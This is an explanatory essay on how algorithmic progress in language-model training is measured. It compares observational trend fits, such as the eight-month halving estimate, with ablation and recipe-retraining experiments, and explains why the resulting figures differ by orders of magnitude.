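# Correcting observational estimates of algorithmic progress in AI with small-scale experiments

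## Two ways to measure algorithmic progress, and why they disagree

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Forecasters care about it because it lets the same chips produce better models each year. Researchers have measured it for language models in two ways, with very different results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a trend to more than 200 evaluations of models published from 2012 to 2023. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, their trend implies that better algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computation would have. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods and compared them. Their measurements, combined with other researchers'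 estimates for innovations they did not test, come to less than 100-fold. They calculate that this leaves a factor of at least 290 unexplained.

Part of the gap may come from error in the trend, and part from progress that the experiments missed. The two methods also measure somewhat different things.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Researchers commonly approximate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the words and word-pieces in its training text). Gundlach and colleagues run their small experiments at around 10^16 FLOP. They estimate that a notable model in 2023 used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a million times more.

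Researchers usually measure a model's performance by its loss, which is its average error in predicting text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 1% chance would have a loss of 4.6, which would fall to 2.3 if the chance were 10%. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that no model can remove is called the irreducible loss, and Gundlach and colleagues set it at 1.9 for the web text they use. Any loss above that is the model's excess loss.

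It shrinks in a regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, parameters or data grow, and in its simplest form it reads

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, C the training compute, and A and α are constants that depend on the algorithm. The scaling exponent α says how steeply excess loss falls. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the excess loss. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, excess loss against compute makes a straight line, and α is its steepness.

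### The size of a gain

If an old training recipe needs 6 units of compute to reach some loss and a new one needs 2, the new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 3×. "Algorithm" here includes the model's architecture, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the way developers split a compute budget between a larger model and more text.

The gain may not be 3× at every compute budget, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), where the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. In the example, f(6) = 3, but f(6,000,000) could be different. The invented numbers below show the two most important cases. In the first, the new algorithm has the same scaling exponent as the old one, so their lines on the graph are parallel. In the second, the new algorithm's line is steeper.

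| Excess loss to reach | Compute, old algorithm | Compute, parallel algorithm | Gain | Compute, steeper algorithm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6 | 2 | 3× | 2 | 3× |
| 1.0 | 600 | 200 | 3× | 100 | 6× |
| 0.5 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 3× | 5,000 | 12× |
| 0.25 | 6,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 3× | 250,000 | 24× |

Halving the excess loss takes a hundred times more compute with the old algorithm. The parallel algorithm also needs a hundredfold increase, so its gain is scale-invariant. The steeper algorithm needs only a fiftyfold increase, so its gain doubles at every row and is scale-dependent. In general, the gain is proportional to C raised to the power 1 − α_old/α_new, and this power is zero when the two exponents α_old and α_new are equal.

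The two new algorithms would look identical to a researcher who tested them at the scale of the top row. A researcher who tested only at the far larger scale of the bottom row would report 24× for the steeper algorithm, and a colleague who had reported 3× would be equally correct. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) concludes that one test is enough for an algorithm known in advance to be scale-invariant, while a scale-dependent one needs tests at many scales.

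The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes the extra compute that old algorithms need to match new ones from the compute that new algorithms save in matching old ones. People often treat these two quantities as one, and they are equal when the lines are parallel. They differ for the steeper algorithm in the table, although both are valid measures of its advantage over the old one. The old algorithm would need 60,000 units of compute to match what the new one achieves with 5,000, a factor of 12. The new algorithm would need about 600 units to match what the old one achieves with 5,000, a factor of only about 8.

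### What a trend fit and an experiment can show

A trend fit uses data from existing models. Researchers record each model's training compute (or parameters and data), a measure of its performance and its publication date, then fit a scaling law with an added term for time. They attribute any improvement that growth in resources does not explain to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for inputs. Such an estimate is observational because it relies on what developers chose to train and publish, without a controlled comparison.

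The main advantage of observational estimates is that they draw on real models, some of them large, whose performance reflects every technique their developers used, including those nobody has thought to test separately. Their weakness is that the improvement attributed to algorithms is whatever is left over after accounting for compute. Compute and algorithms improved over the same years, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

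Observational estimates can also be biased because developers choose how much compute and data to use partly according to how good their algorithms are, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. A developer whose algorithms are well ahead may stop at a modest budget because its model already leads the field, which makes the fit overstate progress. But if the developers with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the fit understates it. Whitfill does not claim to know which pattern dominates.

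The estimates therefore vary widely. In a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 trend fit, collected the published observational estimates for pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text. Their error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho still thinks that progress of several-fold a year is likely, since different approaches keep giving figures in that range, but is not confident in any one number.

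A controlled experiment avoids the selection problem because the researcher, not the market, decides which algorithm gets which budget. In an ablation, the researcher removes or reverts one component of a modern recipe, retrains the model, and measures how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted the activation function to an older version, the model needed 1.17× as much compute. They held the rest of the recipe and the data fixed and retuned the learning rate for each variant, so the difference can be attributed to the activation function. Ho and colleagues themselves recommend experiments over trend fits for judging single innovations.

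Experiments are limited in scale. The models that Gundlach and colleagues used to compare scaling had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and a full set of runs took roughly 12 hours. An experiment also measures only the innovations that someone thought to include. Old methods may look worse than they were if nobody now knows how to tune them well, which would inflate the measured gain.

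Neither method alone settles whether gains depend on scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated progress from benchmark scores instead of loss. They had to assume that gains are the same at every scale, because they had too few comparable models at different scales to test this. Experimenters can test it, but only over the range of compute they can afford.

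### Three questions that share a name

"How fast is algorithmic progress?" can mean at least three things.

Algorithmic progress can mean progress at fixed compute, or how much more efficient next year's algorithms would be if every developer had to keep this year's training budget permanently. People need this rate to judge whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI without new chips, or to design a legal cap on the size of training runs. The rate is the same at every budget if gains are scale-invariant, but if they are scale-dependent, it has to be stated for a particular budget. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that total progress up to 2023 could be only about 20× at 10^16 FLOP, against roughly 3,360× at the compute of notable 2023 models. The larger number is an extrapolation far beyond their experiments.

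Algorithmic progress can also mean progress along the compute frontier, which Gundlach and colleagues take to be the rising trend in the training compute of notable models, about 4.1× a year. By this measure, an old idea can keep adding to progress as compute grows. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a simple example. In 2017 and 2018, language modelling moved from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the architecture that modern language models use. Suppose the Transformer was N times more efficient than the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the scale of 2025, and nobody invented anything in between. A trend fit would still show a further tenfold of algorithmic progress over those seven years. Likewise, in the table above, the steeper algorithm's advantage over the old one grows from 3× to 24× as a developer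 adds compute, even with no new ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a toy model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, and capability then stays at T². The paper presents this as an extreme case, not as a description of the world, but it shows that a rate measured while compute was growing could be badly misleading about what happens when compute stops growing.

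The third meaning is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls after one developer has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at 16× to 60× a year, depending on how one averages. Followers have help that the first developer lacked. They know that the capability is achievable, and they can train on text written by a stronger model or use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Anson Ho's post cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute.

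Catch-up figures are also fragile. In the full version of the MIRI post, the yearly rate for a single capability level ranges from about 2× to about 30,000×, and a commenter objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues give an example of how such figures can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly rate of algorithmic progress would give 5^12, or about 244 million-fold a year.

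The preferred model of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumes that efficiency depends on the date but not on scale, so it gives one number for both the fixed-compute rate and the rate along the frontier. Most of the small experiments measure progress at a fixed, very low compute budget. If the largest gains depend on scale, 22,000× could be roughly right for progress along the frontier and less than 100× for progress at that low budget. Gundlach and colleagues favour this explanation. It does not answer Whitfill's objection to the trend fit, which would apply even if every gain were scale-invariant.

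### Better data inside the "algorithmic" figure

Apart from scale, the two measures also differ because most observational figures include improvements in training data as well as in algorithms. A model trained on cleaner text reaches a given performance with less compute, and a trend fit can't distinguish that gain from the effect of a better architecture. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this about their own estimate. In the later newsletter post, Anson Ho says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, uses "software progress" instead, and suggests that better data may account for most of it.

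Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. They chose a public training recipe and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss is a poor measure when the training text changes, so they scored the models on fairly easy benchmark questions. At the largest budget, six years of better data improved efficiency 12.0×, and six years of better recipes improved it 3.7×. Data and recipes together improved efficiency 1.57× a year, about half the 3× that the trend implies, so the shortfall is not specific to one team's experiments.

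Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the data in their experiments, so their total of less than 100× includes a 3× gain from data based on earlier work. Replacing that 3× with 12× would raise the total to about 300×, which is still about 70 times smaller than the trend. This is only a rough comparison, because the two data figures cover different years and use different measures.

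## Examining the observational estimate

The 2024 trend fit by Ho and colleagues is still a common starting point for estimating the rate of algorithmic progress. They estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses this rate to help set its baseline. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year, with this estimate at the bottom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a rate of roughly 2× to 6×, which matches the interval that Ho and colleagues first published, though that interval has since become much wider.

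### How the trend fit works

Ho and colleagues collected about 400 language models from some 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. Each model had a score on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, three text datasets long used to test language models. About 231 models had the loss, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size that the fit requires. Ho and colleagues then kept at most three models per paper, which excluded about 50 more.

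They started from a scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from having a finite model, and the third is the loss from having finite data. To model progress over time, the authors assume that better algorithms act like steady exponential growth in both N and D, so a model published t years after a reference date performs as if it had N × e^(gt) parameters and D × e^(ht) tokens. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the halving time is ln 2 / (g + h).

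The eight-month halving time follows from the fitted values. The exponents are 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data. At fixed resources, the parameter term shrinks by about 0.4% a year and the data term by about 3.6%. Dividing each yearly fall by its exponent gives g = 0.004 / 0.068, or about 0.06, and h = 0.036 / 0.040, or 0.90. Their sum is 0.96, which means a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The authors report a median of 8.4 months after refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the data.

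Only the combined rate of progress is stable in this fit. Nearly all the progress appears as better use of data, but that split is unreliable because neither yearly fall is statistically distinguishable from zero, and in the resamples one tends to be larger when the other is smaller.

Because the calculation divides by the exponent, an error in the estimated effect of compute becomes an error in the rate of algorithmic progress, even if the measured improvement over time is exact. For example, if the true data exponent were 0.08 and the yearly fall were still 3.6%, h would be 0.45 and the halving time would be about 16 months.

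Ho and colleagues chose their formula from about 90 candidates by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted each candidate to all but one of the models, predicted the loss of the one left out, and repeated this for every model. In the version they preferred, A and B differ between the three text collections, while the exponents and rates of progress are shared. This version explains about 91% of the variation in held-out results. It also sets the irreducible loss E to zero, which can't be literally right, but the data were too noisy to estimate E. A version that includes E gives an estimate of 8.8 months.

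Predicting losses well is weak evidence that a formula correctly separates the contributions of compute and algorithms. The two improved together, so formulas that attribute different shares of progress to each can predict the same losses. Some candidate formulas allowed different scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, and predicted almost as well as the preferred one.

### How uncertain the eight months are

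The preferred model puts the halving time at 8.4 months, but its 95% interval runs from 4.5 months up to 14.3. Pooling the ten candidates that predicted best gives 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. In the version later published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ho and colleagues keep the figure of 8 months but give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

In the 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains that the wider interval comes from updated data, and that a bug Parker Whitfill found in the paper's code did not change the numbers very much. Ho gives the estimate as 3× a year with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. Those bounds correspond to halving times of 22 months and 2 months, so this is evidently the NeurIPS interval, and the 95% is probably a slip for 90%. The original interval works out to 1.8× to 6.3× a year, so the rounded range of 2× to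 6× is out of date, and the upper end is now about ten times higher.

Choices that look minor also move the central estimate. The main analysis measures data by the size of the training set. Ho and colleagues also tried counting every token a model saw in training, including repeats. The halving time fell to 3.5 months, or 11× a year, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months. This version excluded around 90 models whose papers did not state how often they repeated the data. When those models were put back, assuming a single pass through the data for each, the halving time rose back to 9.1 months. Ho and colleagues regard these results as broadly consistent, which is fair given the overlapping intervals, but the two central estimates differ by a factor of more than two.

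They also fitted the trend without any Transformers. The central estimate barely changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. Data from the older architectures alone were therefore not enough to show that there had been any progress.

The scores may not be comparable across papers. The papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by only about 10%. In one older model, switching from whole words to word-pieces lowered it by about 30% with no change in architecture. According to the observational study, most such differences probably act as noise, though this one may exaggerate progress from the first GPT models onwards. The study also calculates that the reduction in loss from longer context (the amount of preceding text a model can use) may have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic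 progress. An experiment that holds context length fixed would miss that contribution.

### What the 22,000× covers

A gain of 22,000× takes 14.4 halvings. That is 9.6 years at 8 months per halving, 10.1 years at 8.4 months, and 9.4 years at the pooled estimate of 7.8 months.

Ho and colleagues' dataset begins in 2012, but they apply the 22,000× figure to 2014–2023 because the earliest model whose training compute they knew was published in 2014. The start of 2014 to the end of 2023 is ten years, which fits the figure reasonably well. The figure does not fit 2012–2023. Over eleven years, 22,000× is only 2.5× a year, whereas a halving time of 8 months means 2.8× a year, or about 93,000× in total. A comparison between experiments and the trend has to use the same years for both.

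The authors call the 22,000× figure a naive extrapolation. Their data contain no gain of even 10,000×, which they find unsurprising because early researchers were unlikely to have trained language models with huge amounts of compute.

Compounding also turns moderate uncertainty about the yearly rate into very large uncertainty about the total. This table shows the total after ten years at each halving time.

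| Halving time | Where it comes from | Gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | Slow end of the updated interval | 1.5× | 44× |
| 14.3 months | Slow end of the original interval | 1.8× | about 340× |
| 8.4 months | Original central estimate | 2.7× | about 20,000× |
| 4.5 months | Fast end of the original interval | 6.3× | about 100 million× |
| 2 months | Fast end of the updated interval | 64× | more than 10^18× |

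The experimental total of less than 100× lies outside the original interval but may well lie inside the updated one. The experiments therefore contradict the trend's central estimate, but they do not clearly contradict the trend once its statistical uncertainty is included. This agreement is weak, because an interval that also allows a gain of 10^18 rules out very little. A researcher who corrects the trend should carry the whole interval through the calculation, because correcting only the 22,000× figure would give a misleadingly exact answer.

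### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed capability

Another observational method needs no scaling law. A researcher picks a level of capability and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The researcher then plots the logarithm of these models' training compute against the date and fits a line, whose slope gives the yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

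Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did something similar for image recognition in 2020. They re-implemented 15 popular models and found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it originally had, a halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the answer depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen. They estimated halving times for several levels on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The last column converts them into yearly gains.

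| Images classified correctly | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The halving time varies more than tenfold. The yearly gain, which compounds, varies by a factor of more than 80,000.

If the level is easy, older models could have reached it with modestly more compute, and newer algorithms account for little of the improvement. If it is close to the best anyone has achieved, older models might not have reached it with any realistic amount of compute, so almost all of the improvement counts as algorithmic. Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a level by fitting a statistical model to the whole dataset. Their main estimate for image recognition is that the compute needed to reach a given level halves every 9 months, with a 95%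 interval of 4 to 25 months. Ho and colleagues later adapted this approach to language.

They also suggest that re-implementing old models can understate progress, because the new versions may benefit from modern software libraries. The same concern applies to experiments on old language models.

There are often very few record-setting models, and developers rarely publish how much compute they used for training. Suppose that compute requirements fall 3× a year and that each compute estimate may be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. Two models released a year apart could then imply any rate from 0.75× to 12× a year, and two released six months apart could imply anything from about 0.2× to 48× a year. These errors do not average out, because a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to set a record and enter the calculation, while one whose compute is overestimated usually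 drops out.

Results for language models vary in the same way. Ho and colleagues tracked the compute needed to match three models and found halving times of 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. They did not rely on these numbers for their main result.

The estimate also depends on which developers' models are included. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They tracked the compute needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The required compute fell 50-fold among ten major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small ones.

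### Newer estimates

The original fit inferred the effect of compute from models that also differed in their algorithms. Two estimates from 2025 address this weakness by using families of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. This brings them closer to a controlled experiment, but each rests on very few families.

Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They assume that capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each, and got an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. This implies algorithmic progress of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

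The result depends strongly on k. Using only Llama 2 gives 4× a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. When k is lower, less of the improvement is attributed to compute and more to algorithms. The authors are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. The main analysis follows the most capable models. Following the models with the best algorithms instead raised the estimate to 9×.

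Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made a similar calculation using the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Whitfill and colleagues divided the growth rate of the time horizon by its sensitivity to compute, then subtracted the growth rate of compute. This gave algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. They estimated the sensitivity from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and warn that it may not hold for other models. They also had to adjust for Meta's use of the same text to train every size of Llama 3.1, which meant the larger models did not get proportionally more data.

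Mertens and colleagues went back to a single large regression but gave each major developer its own level of efficiency. With those differences accounted for, the progress shared by all developers is 7.5× between the study's first period (late 2022 to September 2023) and its last (July 2024 to March 2025), or roughly 3.5× a year measured between the periods' midpoints.

That number seems less reliable on closer examination. The regression coefficients imply a gain of about 7.8× by the middle period and no further gain after it, rather than a steady yearly trend. For the 122 models from major developers, they imply a gain of only 2.2× over the whole span, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. When those models are split in half by training compute, the estimated gain is 1.7× for the smaller ones and about 50× for the larger ones. Gains that grow with scale would explain the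 difference, but 61 models in each half is a small sample.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Central rate per year | Interval | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on three text collections, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× (95%), later 1.5×–64× (90%) | Pre-training algorithms and better data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Index of 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1×–50× across Llama families | Mostly pre-training, better data, some post-training; no models the authors classed as distilled |
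| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | Least compute at fixed benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2×–200× (80%), around an overall guess of 20× for the next year | Pre-training, better data, distillation, some post-training |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | METR time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9×–37× (95%) | Mostly pre-training, better data, some post-training |
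| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | About 3.5× | None given | Progress shared by all developers, including data and fine-tuning; no reasoning models |
| Anson Ho's judgement for Epoch AI (2026) | None; based on the published estimates | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) | All training, including post-training |

Every interval in the table contains all the rates from 2× to 6× a year. Over ten years, 2× a year compounds to about 1,000× and 6× to about 60 million×. The agreement between approaches that reassures Ho is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the approaches are not fully independent. Whitfill and colleagues and the MIRI post both use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and both estimates based on model families use Llama 3.1. The approaches also share several assumptions, and a mistake in one of those would push all the estimates in the same direction.

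### Assumptions that an experiment could test

Four assumptions matter most when comparing the trend with experiments.

1. All developers have equally good algorithms in a given year. The 2024 fit knows only a model's publication date, so it treats every model from the same moment as equally advanced. Ho now calls this "clearly false". Mertens and colleagues find that some developers use compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Even within one developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. These differences include data, fine-tuning and errors in the compute estimates, so they overstate the differences in algorithms alone, but they are too large to ignore. They leave room for the selection bias that Whitfill describes, which an experimenter can avoid by training one fixed recipe at several budgets.

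2. A gain is the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls models that assume this misspecified. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the effect of compute changed between their three periods and found no statistically significant change, but their data span only two and a half years, long after the move to Transformers. The direct test is to train an old and a new algorithm at several budgets and compare how steeply their losses fall.

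3. Better data counts as a better algorithm. None of the estimates in the table separates the two. An experimenter can do so by training old and new recipes on identical text, or by varying text and recipe separately, as Patel and Han did.

4. Post-training can be left out. The 2024 fit covers pre-training only, so on this point it is a fair comparison for experiments that measure pre-training loss. The newer estimates include some post-training, but developers publish too little about its compute for anyone to measure the gain properly. An experimenter could apply older and newer post-training methods to the same pre-trained model and count the compute of both stages. Small models may be the wrong place to try this. In the post for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that training a model to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time at the scale of GPT-2, even though it became very important for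 much larger models.

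## Designing the small-scale experiment

An experimenter can check the trend in three main ways. The first is to revert the components of a modern training recipe one at a time, as Gundlach and colleagues did. The second is to train models with complete recipes from different years. The third, which needs the fewest resources, is to analyse the records of a competition to train a small model quickly.

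Reverting components shows where a gain comes from, but it misses any innovation that isn't on the experimenter's list. Retraining whole recipes includes unlisted changes, but it doesn't show which changes mattered. Competition records come from people who had a strong incentive to tune their methods well, but only for a single target. In all three designs, choices that look like technical details can change the estimate several-fold.

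### AlexNet and its successors

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the image-recognition study that found a 44-fold gain, is an early example of retraining whole recipes. Hernandez and Brown set the target at AlexNet's result on ImageNet, where the correct label was among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. They then counted the operations that later models needed to reach that target. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 model, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and half as many operations per pass.

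Hernandez and Brown mostly used open-source versions of the models with the suggested settings, and did little tuning. The one setting they changed was the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The original schedule cut the learning rate tenfold at set intervals. Many models reached AlexNet's accuracy after exactly 31 passes through the training data, when the first cut came, so the result partly reflected the schedule rather than the architecture. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every model except AlexNet, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

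The length of the old model's training run also affects the measured gain. AlexNet trained for 90 passes over the data but had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30×. Other choices probably made the measured gain too small. AlexNet was the right size for AlexNet-level accuracy, while some later models were too big for it. Shrinking ResNet-50, a 2015 model, made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching the target. VGG-11 needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although it ended up more accurate. Hernandez and Brown think their total underestimates progress, mainly because it leaves out what AlexNet contributed by reaching a level that no earlier model had.

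Erdil and Besiroglu objected that such results depend on the accuracy level chosen, though Hernandez and Brown found a similar rate at the one other level they checked. The compute needed to match ResNet-50 fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months, compared with every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy level. The rate differed far more between tasks. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a model published three years earlier, a halving every 6 months.

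### Retraining recipes and data from 2019 to 2025

Patel and Han applied the same design to language models, combining public recipes and public corpora (collections of training text) from seven different years. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and differ in the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), position encoding, normalisation, activation function and starting parameter values. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. To build corpora like UltraFineWeb, developers start with scrapes of the whole web and train a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

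The procedure has five steps.

1. Give every run the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the same context length of 2,048 tokens and the same batch size.
2. Tune the peak learning rate at five combinations of model size and data, and fit a formula that predicts the best rate for the other runs.
3. At each of five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, train models of several sizes and keep the size with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus.
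4. Score these models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds, which set the random numbers used in training, to see how much of a difference is noise.
5. Plot score against compute for each combination. Take the score that the old recipe or corpus reaches at some budget, find the smallest budget at which the new one reaches it, and divide.

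Training with the newest recipe took about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP to match what the oldest achieved with 10^19, a gain of 3.7×. With the newest corpus, matching the oldest took about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, a gain of 12.0×. Over six years, these gains are equivalent to 1.24× a year for recipes and 1.51× a year for data.

Step 3 gives each recipe a model of suitable size for the budget, which avoids a problem in the AlexNet study. Using separate runs for each budget also means that no recipe has to reach its target partway through a learning-rate schedule designed for a longer run.

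OpenWebText's small size probably isn't what makes the data gain so large. At a common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. Training with the old recipes would therefore have required little or no repetition of data. This doesn't show whether larger models gain as much from better data.

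Using one recipe and one corpus to represent each year is harder to defend. The Pile is newer than OpenWebText but did much worse in this experiment. Its makers wanted variety, so they included research papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, little of which helps with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. Patel and Han acknowledge that their multipliers are sensitive to such choices.

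### Why the two gains do not multiply to the total

Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data. The joint improvement was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the separate improvements of 3.7× and 12.0× gives about 44×, roughly three times the measured joint improvement (the match with the AlexNet figure is a coincidence).

This is surprising because Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a formula in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed amount to the score. The formula explains 88% of the variance. If scores also rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for every combination, then adding score gains would be the same as multiplying compute gains, and the joint gain would be 44×.

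Different reference scores could explain the discrepancy. Patel and Han's method allows a different reference score for each comparison, and the measured gain depends on that score unless the curves of score against compute are parallel. For example, a recipe gain measured on a good corpus starts from a higher score than the joint comparison does.

The curves may also differ in steepness. The two separate gains add up to 1.65 orders of magnitude, while the joint gain is 1.18. If the score improvements add up exactly, the curve for the new recipe on new data would have to be about 1.4 times as steep as the curves used to calculate the separate gains, which seems quite possible.

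Random noise is a less likely explanation. Patel and Han's one-standard-deviation error bar for the joint gain runs from 11× to 20× over six years. Even the low ends of the error bars for the separate gains multiply to 26×, which is above that range. However, Patel and Han expect the real uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars show, because they could do only limited tuning.

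The 88% figure is also weaker evidence of independence than it appears. It describes scores rather than compute, and it comes from a single budget with one run per combination. Only one of the 49 combinations pairs the newest recipe with the newest corpus, so a shortfall there would hardly change the percentage.

An experimenter can avoid the puzzle by using the same reference score for every comparison. The gains then multiply exactly, but their sizes depend on the order in which the changes are made. If both separate figures start from the 2019 recipe on 2019 data, new data adds only about 4× once the recipe is modern, and a new recipe adds only 1.25× once the data are modern. The trend includes better data as well as better algorithms, so it should be compared with the joint 15×. Multiplying the full 12.0× from new data into a total for algorithms would probably overstate the result.

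### Using the records of a competition

In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, people compete to train a language model about the size of GPT-2 Small as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model can use at most about 124 million parameters per token and must reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text from FineWeb, a public web corpus. Every record comes with its code and training curve. Hans Gundlach, who led the ablation study, used these records to measure algorithmic progress with model size and data fixed.

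Gundlach estimates that the compute needed to reach the target fell about 30-fold, or 1.6× a year. The yearly rate depends on the dates used. The competition is only about two years old, but Gundlach treats its starting point as equivalent to GPT-2 and spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026. Over two years, a 30-fold gain would be more than 5× a year. The longer period makes more sense if contestants mostly collected existing innovations than if they invented much of what they used.

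The result is close to the 1.58× a year that Gundlach derives from the ablation study for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP, but that figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, whereas the speedrun began with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the ablation study predicts a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that the ablations missed some innovations and that contestants over-optimised for the benchmark.

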